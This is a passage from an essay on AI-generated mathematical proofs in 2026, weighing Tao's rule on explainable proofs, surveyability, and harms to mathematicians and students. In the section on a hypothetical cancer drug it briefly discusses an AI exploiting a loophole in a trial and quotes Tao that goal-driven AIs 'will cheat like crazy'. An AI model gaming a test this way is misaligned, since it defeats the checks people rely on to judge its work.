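Tao drew a rule of thumb from the five stages: authors should not publish a result unless they can show they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that credits earlier work. He added that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it. He offered the rule as a comment on the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of 23 recommendations from June 2026 that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed.

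The part about publishing is easy to defend because it moves the work of explanation from volunteers to the people who want the credit. The submitters on the Erdős website who said they could not judge their own proofs would have to study them or find a partner who could judge them. It also does not limit how much of the proof an AI may find. Idrissi, who also thinks that authors must be able to explain what they publish, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem.

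A talk is harder to fake than a paper if experts can ask questions. Without questions, an author could recite an AI-written script. Tao's essay lists an existing venue for talks, the peer-reviewed video journal *Mathematical Discourse*. But if journals required a talk for every paper, authors would have a reason to train for it, and Goodhart's law would apply to talks too.

The rule works badly if publishing includes posting a proof online. Alpöge could not supply a readable account of the Riemann proof, so the strict rule would have required him to keep the proof to himself. Rubinstein could not then have checked it or begun to explain it. Because people can sometimes digest a proof only after its release, the rule makes more sense for journals than for public archives. Consistent with this, Tao described the proof in November as undigested and directed readers to the discussion, but did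 not object to its release.

Tao's claim that an unexplained proof is incomplete is more controversial. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, has a different priority. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, posted on Tao's blog hours before the Caltech lecture, Hales (2026) wrote that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilization. This priority reflects his own experience: after he announced his proof in 1998, referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to verify it formally, which finished in 2014 and provided the certainty that the referees could not.

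Tao's rule does not exclude the Kepler proof. The proof relies on computer calculations too long for anyone to follow line by line, but an expert can explain how the problem reduces to those calculations and why they settle it. A proof can therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody understands every step. The rule does not specify how much a speaker may leave to the machine. By 22 November, an expert could have given a good talk on the outline of the Riemann proof, but would have had to trust Lean's check of its central bound.

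The word "incomplete" is harder to apply to the Jacobian counterexample. On 20 July, before the geometric explanation, a speaker could have proved the conjecture false by multiplying out the formulas on a blackboard, but nobody could have given a satisfying reason why they worked. If that calculation counts as a proper explanation, the rule is very easy to satisfy. Otherwise, the disproof was incomplete for a day, even though every reader could see that it was correct.

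If completeness depends on whether a living person can explain a proof, a proof can become complete without any change to its text and become incomplete again when the last expert dies. This is a strange property for a proof, but it makes sense if completeness describes shared knowledge, since people can lose that.

Idrissi writes that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years with an argument he did not understand, the work would not be "done" yet, "even though we know the result is true". This wording keeps the useful part of Tao's rule, making clear to authors and institutions that somebody still has work to do, without casting doubt on a theorem that Lean has verified. For the Riemann hypothesis, the thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide are a first list of that work.

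## What a proof is worth when no one understands it

Like the October result on the zeros of the zeta function, the Riemann proof is useful to people who have not read it. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but to prove that it never fails, he had to assume a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form, so Miller's result no longer depends on that assumption. So far, though, the proof has done little to help students understand why the hypothesis is true.

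### Seven kinds of value

Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes is valuable in at least seven ways. It makes the theorem certain. Other mathematicians can build on the theorem, and cryptographers who need ever larger primes know they will never run out. The proof explains why no finite list of primes can be complete. With a small change, its method also shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of three when divided by four. Many mathematicians find the proof beautiful. A student who discovers it alone practices a kind of reasoning that will be useful again.

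Suppose instead that a machine had proved the theorem in code that nobody could follow.

| Value | What happens if nobody understands the proof |
|---|---|
| Certainty | Survives, if software can check the proof and people can check the statement |
| A result to build on | Survives for anyone who needs only the statement |
| Practical use | Survives where users can test the result, or know that the theorem fits their problem |
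| Explanation | Missing until somebody works it out |
| Reusable method | Missing for people, though an AI system may be able to reuse it |
| Beauty | Missing, apart from any beauty in the statement |
| Training | Nobody gets it from finding the proof, though people may get some from digesting it |

The certainty a proof gives, the foundation it provides for further results and its practical uses depend mainly on the theorem, while explanation, method, beauty and training depend on the proof itself or the search for it.

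How much certainty a proof adds depends on how much people had before. Gowers (2023) pointed out that mathematicians believe unproved statements to varying degrees. They are extremely confident, for example, of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. They were nearly as confident of the Riemann hypothesis, so the November theorem must have surprised few of them. But pure mathematicians accept a statement only once somebody has proved it, and until then every result like Miller's had to carry a condition. The proof removed that condition, which changed what people could build much more than what they believed.

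Granville, a number theorist, begins a discussion of why proofs are desirable with Aristotle, who required a demonstration to start from things "explanatory of the conclusion". In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) describes a loss that is less familiar than the loss of explanation and closer to a loss of beauty. He borrows the term "aura" from the critic Walter Benjamin, who used it for the sense of uniqueness and history that an original artwork has and its copies lack. Names such as Noether's theorem and Hilbert space give mathematics something similar. An AI theorem may have a good proof but no discernible history, which would leave mathematics poorer as a culture even if the theorem were just as useful.

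文婷 reports that in his Caltech lecture, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses. They guide people exploring the surrounding area, and reaching one does not complete the exploration. Failed and partial attempts can teach mathematicians more than the final answer.

### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers have argued about unreadable proofs since the 1970s, when the example was the four-colour theorem. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* recounts that Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England in 1852 when he noticed that he needed only four colours to keep neighbouring counties different. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for every map.

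Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest regions. They showed that this map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, and then that it cannot contain any of them. The easiest arrangement to rule out is a region with only three neighbours. Merging it with one of them gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When the region is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for it and the original map does not need five.

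In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof along these lines with only four cases, one of which he got wrong. Secco and Pereira (2017) write in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that the 1976 proof required more than a thousand, which nobody could construct in practice without a computer. Appel recalled that when Haken's son, then a graduate student, presented the result at Berkeley, people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculations.

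In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he starts from three features of a traditional proof: it convinces people, they can survey it, and they could in principle write it in a formal language. The four-colour proof lacked only the second, because nobody could check all the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to trust the machine on empirical grounds, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew through experience and not by reasoning alone. He wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of it. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* infer that Appel and Haken, as mathematicians, had not seen one either.

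Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that if a good mathematician writes an argument too complex for a reader to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

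The critics have been proved right about certainty. In the 1980s a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the proof, but it did not affect the result, and researchers later verified the whole argument in a proof assistant. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used the four-colour theorem to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the theorem to networks that cannot be drawn without crossings. The proof has done less to explain the theorem. More than 20 years after Appel and Haken, Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find a simpler proof.

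Tymoczko used "survey" for two things, which O. Bradley Bassler later separated. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough. The strategy of the four-colour proof fits in a paragraph, so the proof is globally surveyable, but it is not locally surveyable. The reverse also happens. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, Aaronson recalls William McCune's 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. The proof took half a page, but its substitutions were so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. A reader can verify each substitution without understanding why anyone would try it.

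The Riemann proof was poor in both respects when it came out. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge announced it in four pages, and the Lean code was far too long to check by hand. The guides and outlines that followed have begun to make the proof globally surveyable, which is probably what most mathematicians want from it.

Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough is almost the opposite case, because people could read it and learn a method from it. In 1890 Percy Heawood, who found the mistake, adapted the argument to prove that five colours are enough. Appel and Haken kept its general structure nearly a century later in their correct proof, which left people without a full explanation. *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a philosophical paper, argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value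 as a source of knowledge.

### Rav's truth machine

To isolate what proofs add to theorems, the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that tells you at once whether any precisely stated claim is true or false. Logicians have proved that no such machine can exist, but the argument does not depend on its existence. With such a machine, mathematicians who wanted proofs only to establish truth could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, argued that they would lose most of mathematics, because the methods, constructions and connections are in the proofs. The zbMATH review of the paper calls theorems "mainly tags" for finding one's way around that store of knowledge.

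Mathematicians' behaviour supports Rav. The blog post *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) notes how often they re-prove theorems, which would be pointless if they cared only whether the theorems were true. This is evidence of what mathematicians value, but it does not show that a government or company should value the same things.

Rav's machine, a perfect judge of truth, could also supply formal proofs, though its owner might understand none of them. You could ask whether your theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million characters, then whether one of those proofs begins with the letter a, and so on until you had spelled out a whole proof. With 128 possible symbols, this would take about seven questions per character if each question ruled out half of the remaining symbols. Enayat remarks that current AI makes Rav's oracle look "rather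 technologically modest", because AI also proposes intermediate results, analogies and alternative explanations.

Rav called the formal version of an argument a derivation, and did not count it as a proof in the ordinary sense. This distinction can be overstated. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that some formal proofs are surveyable, and that the designers of two formal languages, Mizar and Isar, aimed for legibility. Even a badly tangled Lean file offers more than a verdict of "true", because people can search it for the method. The compact Lean version of the Riemann proof was a first step towards that. An unread proof may still become valuable in all the ways Rav had in mind, but only if someone works to understand it.

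De Toffoli and Duede apply a similar distinction to the Navier–Stokes announcement. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense, which is an argument that a mechanical procedure can check, from a proof in the intelligible sense, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, communicate and use. The two used to go together, as solutions and understanding did, but AI has separated them. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had supplied an answer, but not yet a solution. They note that the Clay Institute itself says a proof is important because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

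De Toffoli and Duede are equally unwilling to count an intelligible argument with serious gaps as a solution, and they cite the complaint that Thurston's incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock" for others. They also reject the consolation that mathematicians can carry on as chess players did after losing to computers. Chess players can enjoy a game whoever wins, but De Toffoli and Duede think mathematics was never a game of solving problems, since it also includes inventing concepts, unifying fields and educating people.

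De Toffoli and Duede's comparison with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything, is less fair. Nobody in that story knew the question, whereas the Navier–Stokes question was precise, and anyone who hoped to prove that a smooth force can never cause a breakdown now knows to stop. Their argument also depends heavily on the word "solution". An AI developer could accept their use of the word and reply that the answer was what the world needed.

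### The case for answers

AI companies have given two kinds of reason for working on mathematics. The first is that it may improve their models' general reasoning. When OpenAI introduced GPT-f, its early theorem prover, in 2020, its researchers wrote that a proof very likely involves general and flexible reasoning, so an advance in proving theorems may be an advance in reasoning more broadly. If so, a model that can prove hard theorems may also be useful in medicine or engineering, even if nobody understands the theorems. This may well be true, but it gives the proofs no value of their own. A developer could train and test a model on problems that mathematicians have already solved, without publishing hundreds of papers.

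The other reason is that some answers are useful. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in Google's Gemini models, and that this cut the models' training time by 1%.

OpenAI's more recent method for multiplying very large matrices is a harder case, because its practical value is uncertain. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes about 10,000^3, or 10^12, multiplications. The new method's exponent of 9/4 would give about 10,000^(9/4), or 10^9, a thousand times fewer. But an exponent describes only how the work grows with matrix size. If the new method has more than a thousand times as much overhead, the standard one is still faster at this size.

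An engineer can settle this by timing a program, without reading the proof. The engineer can also check the program's output by multiplying a random list of zeros and ones by the supposed product, then comparing the result with that of applying the two original matrices one after the other. A wrong product passes this test with probability at most one half, so its chance of passing 20 such tests is less than one in a million. The tests take far less work than repeating the multiplication by the standard method. People need to understand the question, but they can often manage without understanding the proof. Cohn's claim that usefulness and understanding are inseparable is hard to defend here, unless it means only that the engineer has to understand what matrix multiplication is.

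A short counterexample is good evidence for the same view. People who had been trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture could stop on the day Alpöge announced the map that refuted it. The explanation that followed might have taken much longer if nobody had known there was a counterexample to explain. Once people have an answer, they know where to look for understanding, which is perhaps the best general argument for getting answers first.

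Most proofs are much harder to check than a counterexample. Aaronson mentions the Pythagorean triples problem, which Marijn Heule and colleagues solved by computer in 2016. The problem is whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. You can do it for the numbers up to 7,824, and a laptop can check a suitable colouring almost immediately. The proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes. Software has verified that proof too, so both results are certain, but a person can inspect only the colouring.

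Some mathematicians place most weight on the values that a proof keeps even when no one understands it. Hales cares above all about the reliability of mathematics, and Gowers's problem-solvers see understanding as a means to solutions. In *AI and Math Research*, a discussion on Physics Forums, a participant from outside the field asked more bluntly whether a funder should want results quickly and cheaply, or should "keep gentlemen in endless character-building struggle". The question caricatures training but is reasonable, because someone who pays for a theorem in order to use it is not obliged to pay for a stranger's education as well.

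But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and research scientist at the DeepMind Institute, does not think of progress as a series of answers. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which progress mainly means solving the problems that people have recently designated as major, with a "generative encounter model", in which mathematics is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes. On the second model, people have only begun to find out what November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good for, even though the checklist model counts the problem as finished.

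### Every proof in one library

Gambhir took the checklist to its extreme in the satire that appeared on Tao's blog a few days after the lecture. In a 1941 story, Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible book. Somewhere on its shelves are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and every paper Gambhir will ever write. Gambhir concludes that the library would be the most successful research institution in history by the research standards of 2026.

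Each book in Borges's Library of Babel has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line drawn from 25 symbols, so the number of possible books has more than 1.8 million digits. Almost all the books are gibberish, and the few correct proofs are far outnumbered by proofs that look correct but are not.

Lean would solve only part of this problem. A short program could generate every possible Lean file in order of length and keep the ones Lean accepts. Given unlimited time, it would prove everything that Lean can prove. But with 100 possible symbols, there are 10^200 files of 100 characters, and most of the files Lean accepted would prove something trivial. Proofs were never scarce in this sense, but people lacked a way to find the right one in a reasonable time.

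OpenAI's October release is much better than a corner of Borges's library, because the model answered questions that mathematicians had asked and Lean had verified many of the answers. Selecting them was a large part of the achievement. The satire is a stronger objection to measuring progress by the number of proofs in a repository, since the library would score highest on that measure and help nobody. Gambhir also has a complaint that applies even if every result is correct, which is that OpenAI left others to check and understand the proofs, when the people writing a paper used to do that themselves.

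### A cancer drug and a power plant

In a thought experiment from Tao's lecture, as 文婷 describes it, people's lives depend on the mathematics. Somebody asks an advanced AI for a cancer therapy that will pass a phase III trial, the large study that usually comes before approval. The AI proposes a mixture of unknown chemicals. Its model predicts that the mixture will kill cancer cells, Lean verifies the mathematics, and the mixture passes the trial. Nobody knows how the AI found the mixture, or whether it is a real treatment or only exploits a loophole in the trial procedure. Tao asked whether you would want at least one cancer specialist who understood how the drug worked, one mathematician who could follow the model, or one scientist who understood the AI before you were injected.

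Most people would probably take the drug. But doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, without fully knowing how they work, because trials and long experience show that they help. The proof adds little here because it establishes only that the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions about cells, which may be false, whereas the trial tests the drug on patients.

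Tao's concern about loopholes is a better reason to want understanding. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes him saying that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". If the trial measured whether tumours shrank within six months, a drug could do well without helping anybody live longer. A specialist who understood the mechanism might predict this, although a longer trial would also reveal it. Understanding is most useful for questions that no trial has covered, such as whether the drug is safe for children or alongside other medicines.

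Sahai imagines a case where a full trial is impossible. An AI system proposes a radically new fusion power plant that would produce one terawatt, roughly the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors, and robots are ready to build it. Nobody has operated anything similar. Engineers would need to know how to contain a failure, what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down, and whether the materials will behave as expected.

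The AI might supply a proof that the plant is safe, but, in Sahai's words, "a theorem can only exist within a model". For example, the proof might show that the hot fuel stays confined as long as the walls respond to heat according to a certain formula, but it cannot show that real walls follow the formula. People would need to understand the model, the experimental evidence for it and how uncertain it is, but Sahai does not insist that they repeat the AI's work, even when that work includes proving mathematical guarantees.

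This is a strong argument for having mathematically trained people, but a weaker one for digesting every proof. The engineers could rely on the safety theorem without understanding its proof if they had verified it and understood its assumptions. Sahai makes the best case for pure mathematics as training when proposing a "deployable intellectual reserve" of people whom society could call on to make sense of an important AI discovery. Someone who has spent years struggling with difficult ideas would probably be good at this, even if those ideas never had a use.

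One objection is that AI systems could also examine the model and the experiments and decide whether to build the plant. Sahai calls this "a serious position" and accepts that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision. A study that Sahai links to pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Sahai answers that, if AI systems decided, choices of enormous consequence would rest on reasons that no human community understands. The argument then moves from whether the plant is safe to human agency, which Sahai calls "a value of fundamental importance".

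Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the value explicit. Some economists had suggested that the protesting mathematicians adapt and give up control, and one of them, Joshua Gans, called the episode a "loss of control from incumbents". Loh thinks the mathematicians need a stronger foundation and proposes an axiom: "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." Loh argues that without this axiom, humans would be optional if AI became better at everything from pure mathematics to its applications. Under the axiom, people committed to humanity must steer the research, and they need a mathematical community to do so.

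The axiom alone does not lead that far, because someone could accept it and still conclude that people would flourish most if a more capable AI were in charge. Loh therefore adds that no species has ever surrendered control over its own future to a much less capable one. This is a good reason to worry about what a vastly more capable AI would do, but it is an awkward premise for a plan to keep humans in charge, because it implies that such a plan has never worked. Loh does quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's one good example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, a baby controlling its mother.

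Critics can fairly say that Loh and Sahai state values without arguing for them. Loh acknowledges this with the word "axiom", and notes that some people have called the position "speciesist". But the case for prioritizing answers also depends on values. A funder who wants theorems quickly and cheaply has decided that the explanation and the training are not worth paying for, and no experiment could prove that decision right.

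Evidence still bears on part of the dispute. A government that cared only about safe electricity would want people who understood the plant's model until AI systems had a long record of judging such models well. That reason would weaken as the record improved, but Sahai's would not, because even with a perfect record, the decision would still rest on reasons that no human community understood.

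## How more solutions could harm mathematics

Tao's fourth premise is that further solutions harm mathematics, not just that they add little to it. Its defenders therefore have to identify what mathematics loses and explain how solutions cause that loss. They have mostly pointed to the people drawn to open problems, the problems used to train students, credit for new ideas, referees' time, and a literature that people can follow.

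### The medallists' declaration

The best-known statement of the premise is a declaration that 25 Fields medallists issued on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026, and include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Tao. The text came out of a week of discussion among them, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. Two days before the declaration, he had looked back on his video for OpenAI, which he called "that infamous advertisement". Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao wrote that the situation had become much worse and that companies were racing to build autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

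The medallists call solved problems a proxy for understanding. They also complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They warn that unless willing mathematicians then develop the ideas, these will never become "fully alive" and the chain that passes mathematics from person to person will break. They also write that AI could enhance genuine mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

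The declaration calls on mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, and it invites more signatures. It does not call on the companies to stop, to publish their methods or to pay for anything. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics was in a crisis, but he did not want to tell mathematicians that their temperament was wrong if they worked mainly to solve problems, as he and many others do. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to its models but had never paid him.

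Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding and was dissatisfied for a different reason. Doğan's reply appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians discuss AI. Doğan pointed out that departments count papers and journals compete for results, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing what the profession had rewarded for decades. Doğan thought twenty-five Fields medallists had wasted a chance to use their standing to demand a change in those rewards.

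The other reply on that page is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind and who first posted it on a personal social media account. Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has kept changing, from geometric construction to computer-assisted proof. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not digested, so verified machine proofs would add to what they can use. Such proofs might also force people to decide what is worth understanding. Nguyen compares the loss of prestige to what happened to the skill of finding longitude at sea, which brought great rewards until satellites made it unnecessary.

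The comparison with longitude is weaker than the rest of the reply. Sailors wanted to know their ship's position, and satellites provide it. The medallists complain that solving problems used to produce understanding as well as solutions, and that AI provides only the solutions. Nguyen's remark about undigested theorems is harder to answer, because it describes how mathematicians have worked for at least a century.

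A week after Tao's lecture, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported OpenAI's response to the wider backlash. The pledge is of the same order of magnitude as the computing bill for the Navier–Stokes proof. It could pay people to check and explain results, but it does not replace a problem that somebody was working on.

### Percolation theory and the use of failed attempts

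Two weeks before the declaration, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 signatories, had described that kind of loss in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026). His example was the most famous conjecture in percolation, his own field.

华尔街见闻's *Claude拿下概率论「圣杯」，AI跨过菲尔兹奖终点线* traces the subject to 1957, when Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley asked how liquid gets through a porous material such as a sponge. The material can be modelled as an endless three-dimensional grid of pipes, each open with probability p and blocked otherwise, independently of the others. If p is 0.1, water poured in at one junction soon meets a blocked pipe in every direction, but if p is 0.9, it can probably travel for ever. Between these values is a critical value, p_c, below which there is no infinite network of open pipes and above which there is one. Mathematicians write θ(p) for the chance that a given junction belongs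 to an infinite network, so θ(p) is zero below p_c and positive above it.

The conjecture is that θ(p_c) = 0, meaning that no infinite network exists exactly at the critical value. If this is true, θ rises continuously from zero as more pipes open, instead of jumping at p_c.

The chance θ that a junction belongs to an infinite network is easy to calculate if the pipes form a tree, with two new pipes leading down from every junction. The top junction belongs to an infinite network if at least one of its two pipes is open and leads to a junction with an infinite network below it. If each pipe is open with probability p, then θ = 1 − (1 − pθ)², and for p above 1/2 the solution is θ = (2p − 1)/p². The chance is about 56% at p = 0.6 and about 8% at p = 0.51, and it falls continuously to zero at p = 1/2. In a grid the pipes form loops, so different branches are not independent and this calculation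 does not apply. Mathematicians had settled the flat grid and very high dimensions by other means, but according to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «AI solves a ‘holy grail’ problem from probability theory»*, they had been unable to solve dimensions 3 to 10.

Duminil-Copin tried for years to prove the conjecture and failed, but he counts the experience as a success. He met Vincent Tassion, his main co-author in percolation, because both were working on the same simplified version of the conjecture. A similar question about the Ising model, which describes magnets, led him to work with Michael Aizenman. They answered it with Vladas Sidoravicius, and while answering it they revived the random-current representation, a tool Aizenman had helped develop in the 1980s. It later helped solve many other problems and is now widely used.

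An open problem can therefore bring people together, and their failed attempts can produce ideas that work on other problems. If a machine solves the problem first, fewer people have a reason to try. Duminil-Copin's account is believable because he can name the people and the tool. But he is an exceptionally successful mathematician, and others may have spent as long on the conjecture without producing anything useful. He and Tassion might also have met through another problem.

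In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) treats benefits of this kind as replaceable. Gans compares the medallists' complaint to the end of browsing in libraries, where people used to find interesting books next to the one they had come for, until online search ended the practice. Gans has not been in a library for decades and does not seem to miss them. The analogy is partly fair, but search engines gave readers other ways to come across books, and it is not yet clear what would introduce future pairs of mathematicians like Duminil-Copin and Tassion to each other.

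Duminil-Copin predicted on 30 August that AI would probably prove the conjecture before people did. AI proved it days later, according to Spektrum's *»Fields-Medaillen-würdig«*. Mathematicians found the proof, by Anthropic's model Claude and with a check in Lean, in an online code repository. Olle Häggström's *What a crazy time to be alive* (2026) called the conjecture the number one open problem in percolation theory for many decades. OpenAI's October release then included at least four more papers on percolation. The day after the release, Häggström recalled that he had worked hard on those problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them. By 13 October, Duminil-Copin was saying that AI had "annihilated" his field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

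This distress is the best-documented harm so far. It also affects people whose own problems are still open. In August another percolation theorist wrote that ten results from OpenAI, on subjects outside percolation, "ruined my morning" (tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, estimates that they cost roughly $2,000). It is still only a prediction that such people will leave mathematics or work on less ambitious problems.

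### Why Calegari is not sad

Frank Calegari, a number theorist, quoted Duminil-Copin's reaction to the October release and responded to it. He argues that the central problems of a field are only "the most natural boundaries of our understanding", and that solving one opens new ground. He wrote that even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, it would no more have finished number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry.

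Calegari's main precedent is the classification of finite simple groups, which Tao had used to illustrate the incentive gap. Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for the proof in 1972 and declared the proof complete in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Calegari considers the classification a huge success that failed in one respect, because it cooled interest in the subject. Good questions remained, such as why the Monster, one of the most famous of these groups, exists, but most mathematicians left the subject because its famous problem was solved.

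This precedent supports Tao almost as much as it supports Calegari. With Thurston's account of foliations, there are now two fields in which people who were there say that a run of solutions drove others away. People did all the solving in both, so the danger is not unique to AI, but AI can bring it to more fields at once. Xiaolei Wu, who works on groups, opened the October list and saw almost all the major open problems in the field on it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

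But solutions can also attract people. Calegari has been fascinated for more than 30 years by Roger Apéry's proof that the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which adds the reciprocals of the cubes, cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. He remains interested because there seems to be a deeper theory behind the argument. Henry Cohn, whose essay on AI-generated mathematics Tao posted in September, had tried for many years to solve the problem whose solution won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal. Her solution opened up new lines of work for Cohn too, and he calls it "obviously a net win for everyone, including me".

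In both cases, people could read the proof and take ideas from it. Thurston blamed the decline of foliation theory partly on proofs that outsiders could not follow. A solution seems most likely to drive people out of a field when it removes the famous question and gives them nothing to work with. Many of the October papers did both when they were released. The harm would then shrink as people come to understand the proofs, if anyone is still in the field to do so. Calegari proposes that mathematicians refuse to call a subject finished, look for the paths that the machine skipped, and offer jobs to people who find them.

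### Problems for students

A doctoral student needs a problem that nobody has solved but that a beginner could solve in a few years. If AI solves such problems first, advisers cannot promise that a thesis problem will stay unsolved until the student finishes. Some advisers may then stop taking students, some talented people may choose other careers, and in twenty years there would be fewer experts.

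Nobody has measured how often AI solves a thesis problem before the student does, but even a small monthly risk adds up. If AI has a 2% chance of solving a problem each month, there is about a 48% chance that it won't solve it within three years. At 5% a month, that chance drops to about 16%.

An experiment from the summer suggests that AI can do ordinary mathematical research. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) recounts that Ronnie Cheng finished a paper on matroids, a subject in combinatorics, and gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Without access to Cheng's work, Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof. Weinreich considers the paper typical of most mathematical research. Cheng had volunteered the problem and lost nothing, but a student halfway through the same project would have been much worse off.

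Weinreich also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July, stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a career in research. He is only one adviser, and he expects more from AI than most people do. Henry Bradford, reacting to the October release, worried that bright young people might no longer have the incentive to spend years learning the craft. Daniel Litt went further in August, telling a reporter there was a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These fears are informed, but there are no enrolment figures yet to confirm or refute them.

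Problems suitable for student theses could become scarce even though, as a common reply points out, mathematics cannot run out of problems. A student needs a problem that is hard enough for a degree, easy enough for a beginner and still beyond AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) draws on a pool of 1,273 problems, and AI models rank the list by comparing problems in pairs. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 in the October release. Most of the remaining 410 are too hard for a student's thesis.

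A story in Gowers's essay is a better reply, although he tells it to agree with the medallists. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He began with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37 and 61 for the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125), then the differences between those (12, 18 and 24), and noticed that the second list goes up in equal steps. He never found a proof, but when a teacher later covered the topic he understood it much better because he had discovered it himself.

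He learned this from a problem that somebody had already solved. Students do the same whenever they work through a problem sheet, so AI solutions need not deprive them of practice, as long as they can resist looking up the answer. They would, however, lose a way to prove their ability to a hiring committee, because universities give doctorates for new results. Mathematicians set those rules and can change them, which is Calegari's point about training. Pavel Etingof of MIT also wants students to use the new tools to learn faster. In his guide for beginners, *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises making the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics".

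### Credit, citation and secrecy

Cohn describes open problems as part of an exchange. Mathematicians publish lists of them as an invitation to others, even though someone else may then make the breakthrough they had hoped to make. People who accept benefit from the guidance, and in return they help everyone understand the solution and pose further problems when they can.

An AI company can take open problems without giving anything back. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on the October list, calls open problems a resource that the community built over decades or centuries. Wilton complains that OpenAI named no authors and that its models learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free. If people who share problems and ideas get neither credit nor explanations, they may share fewer of them.

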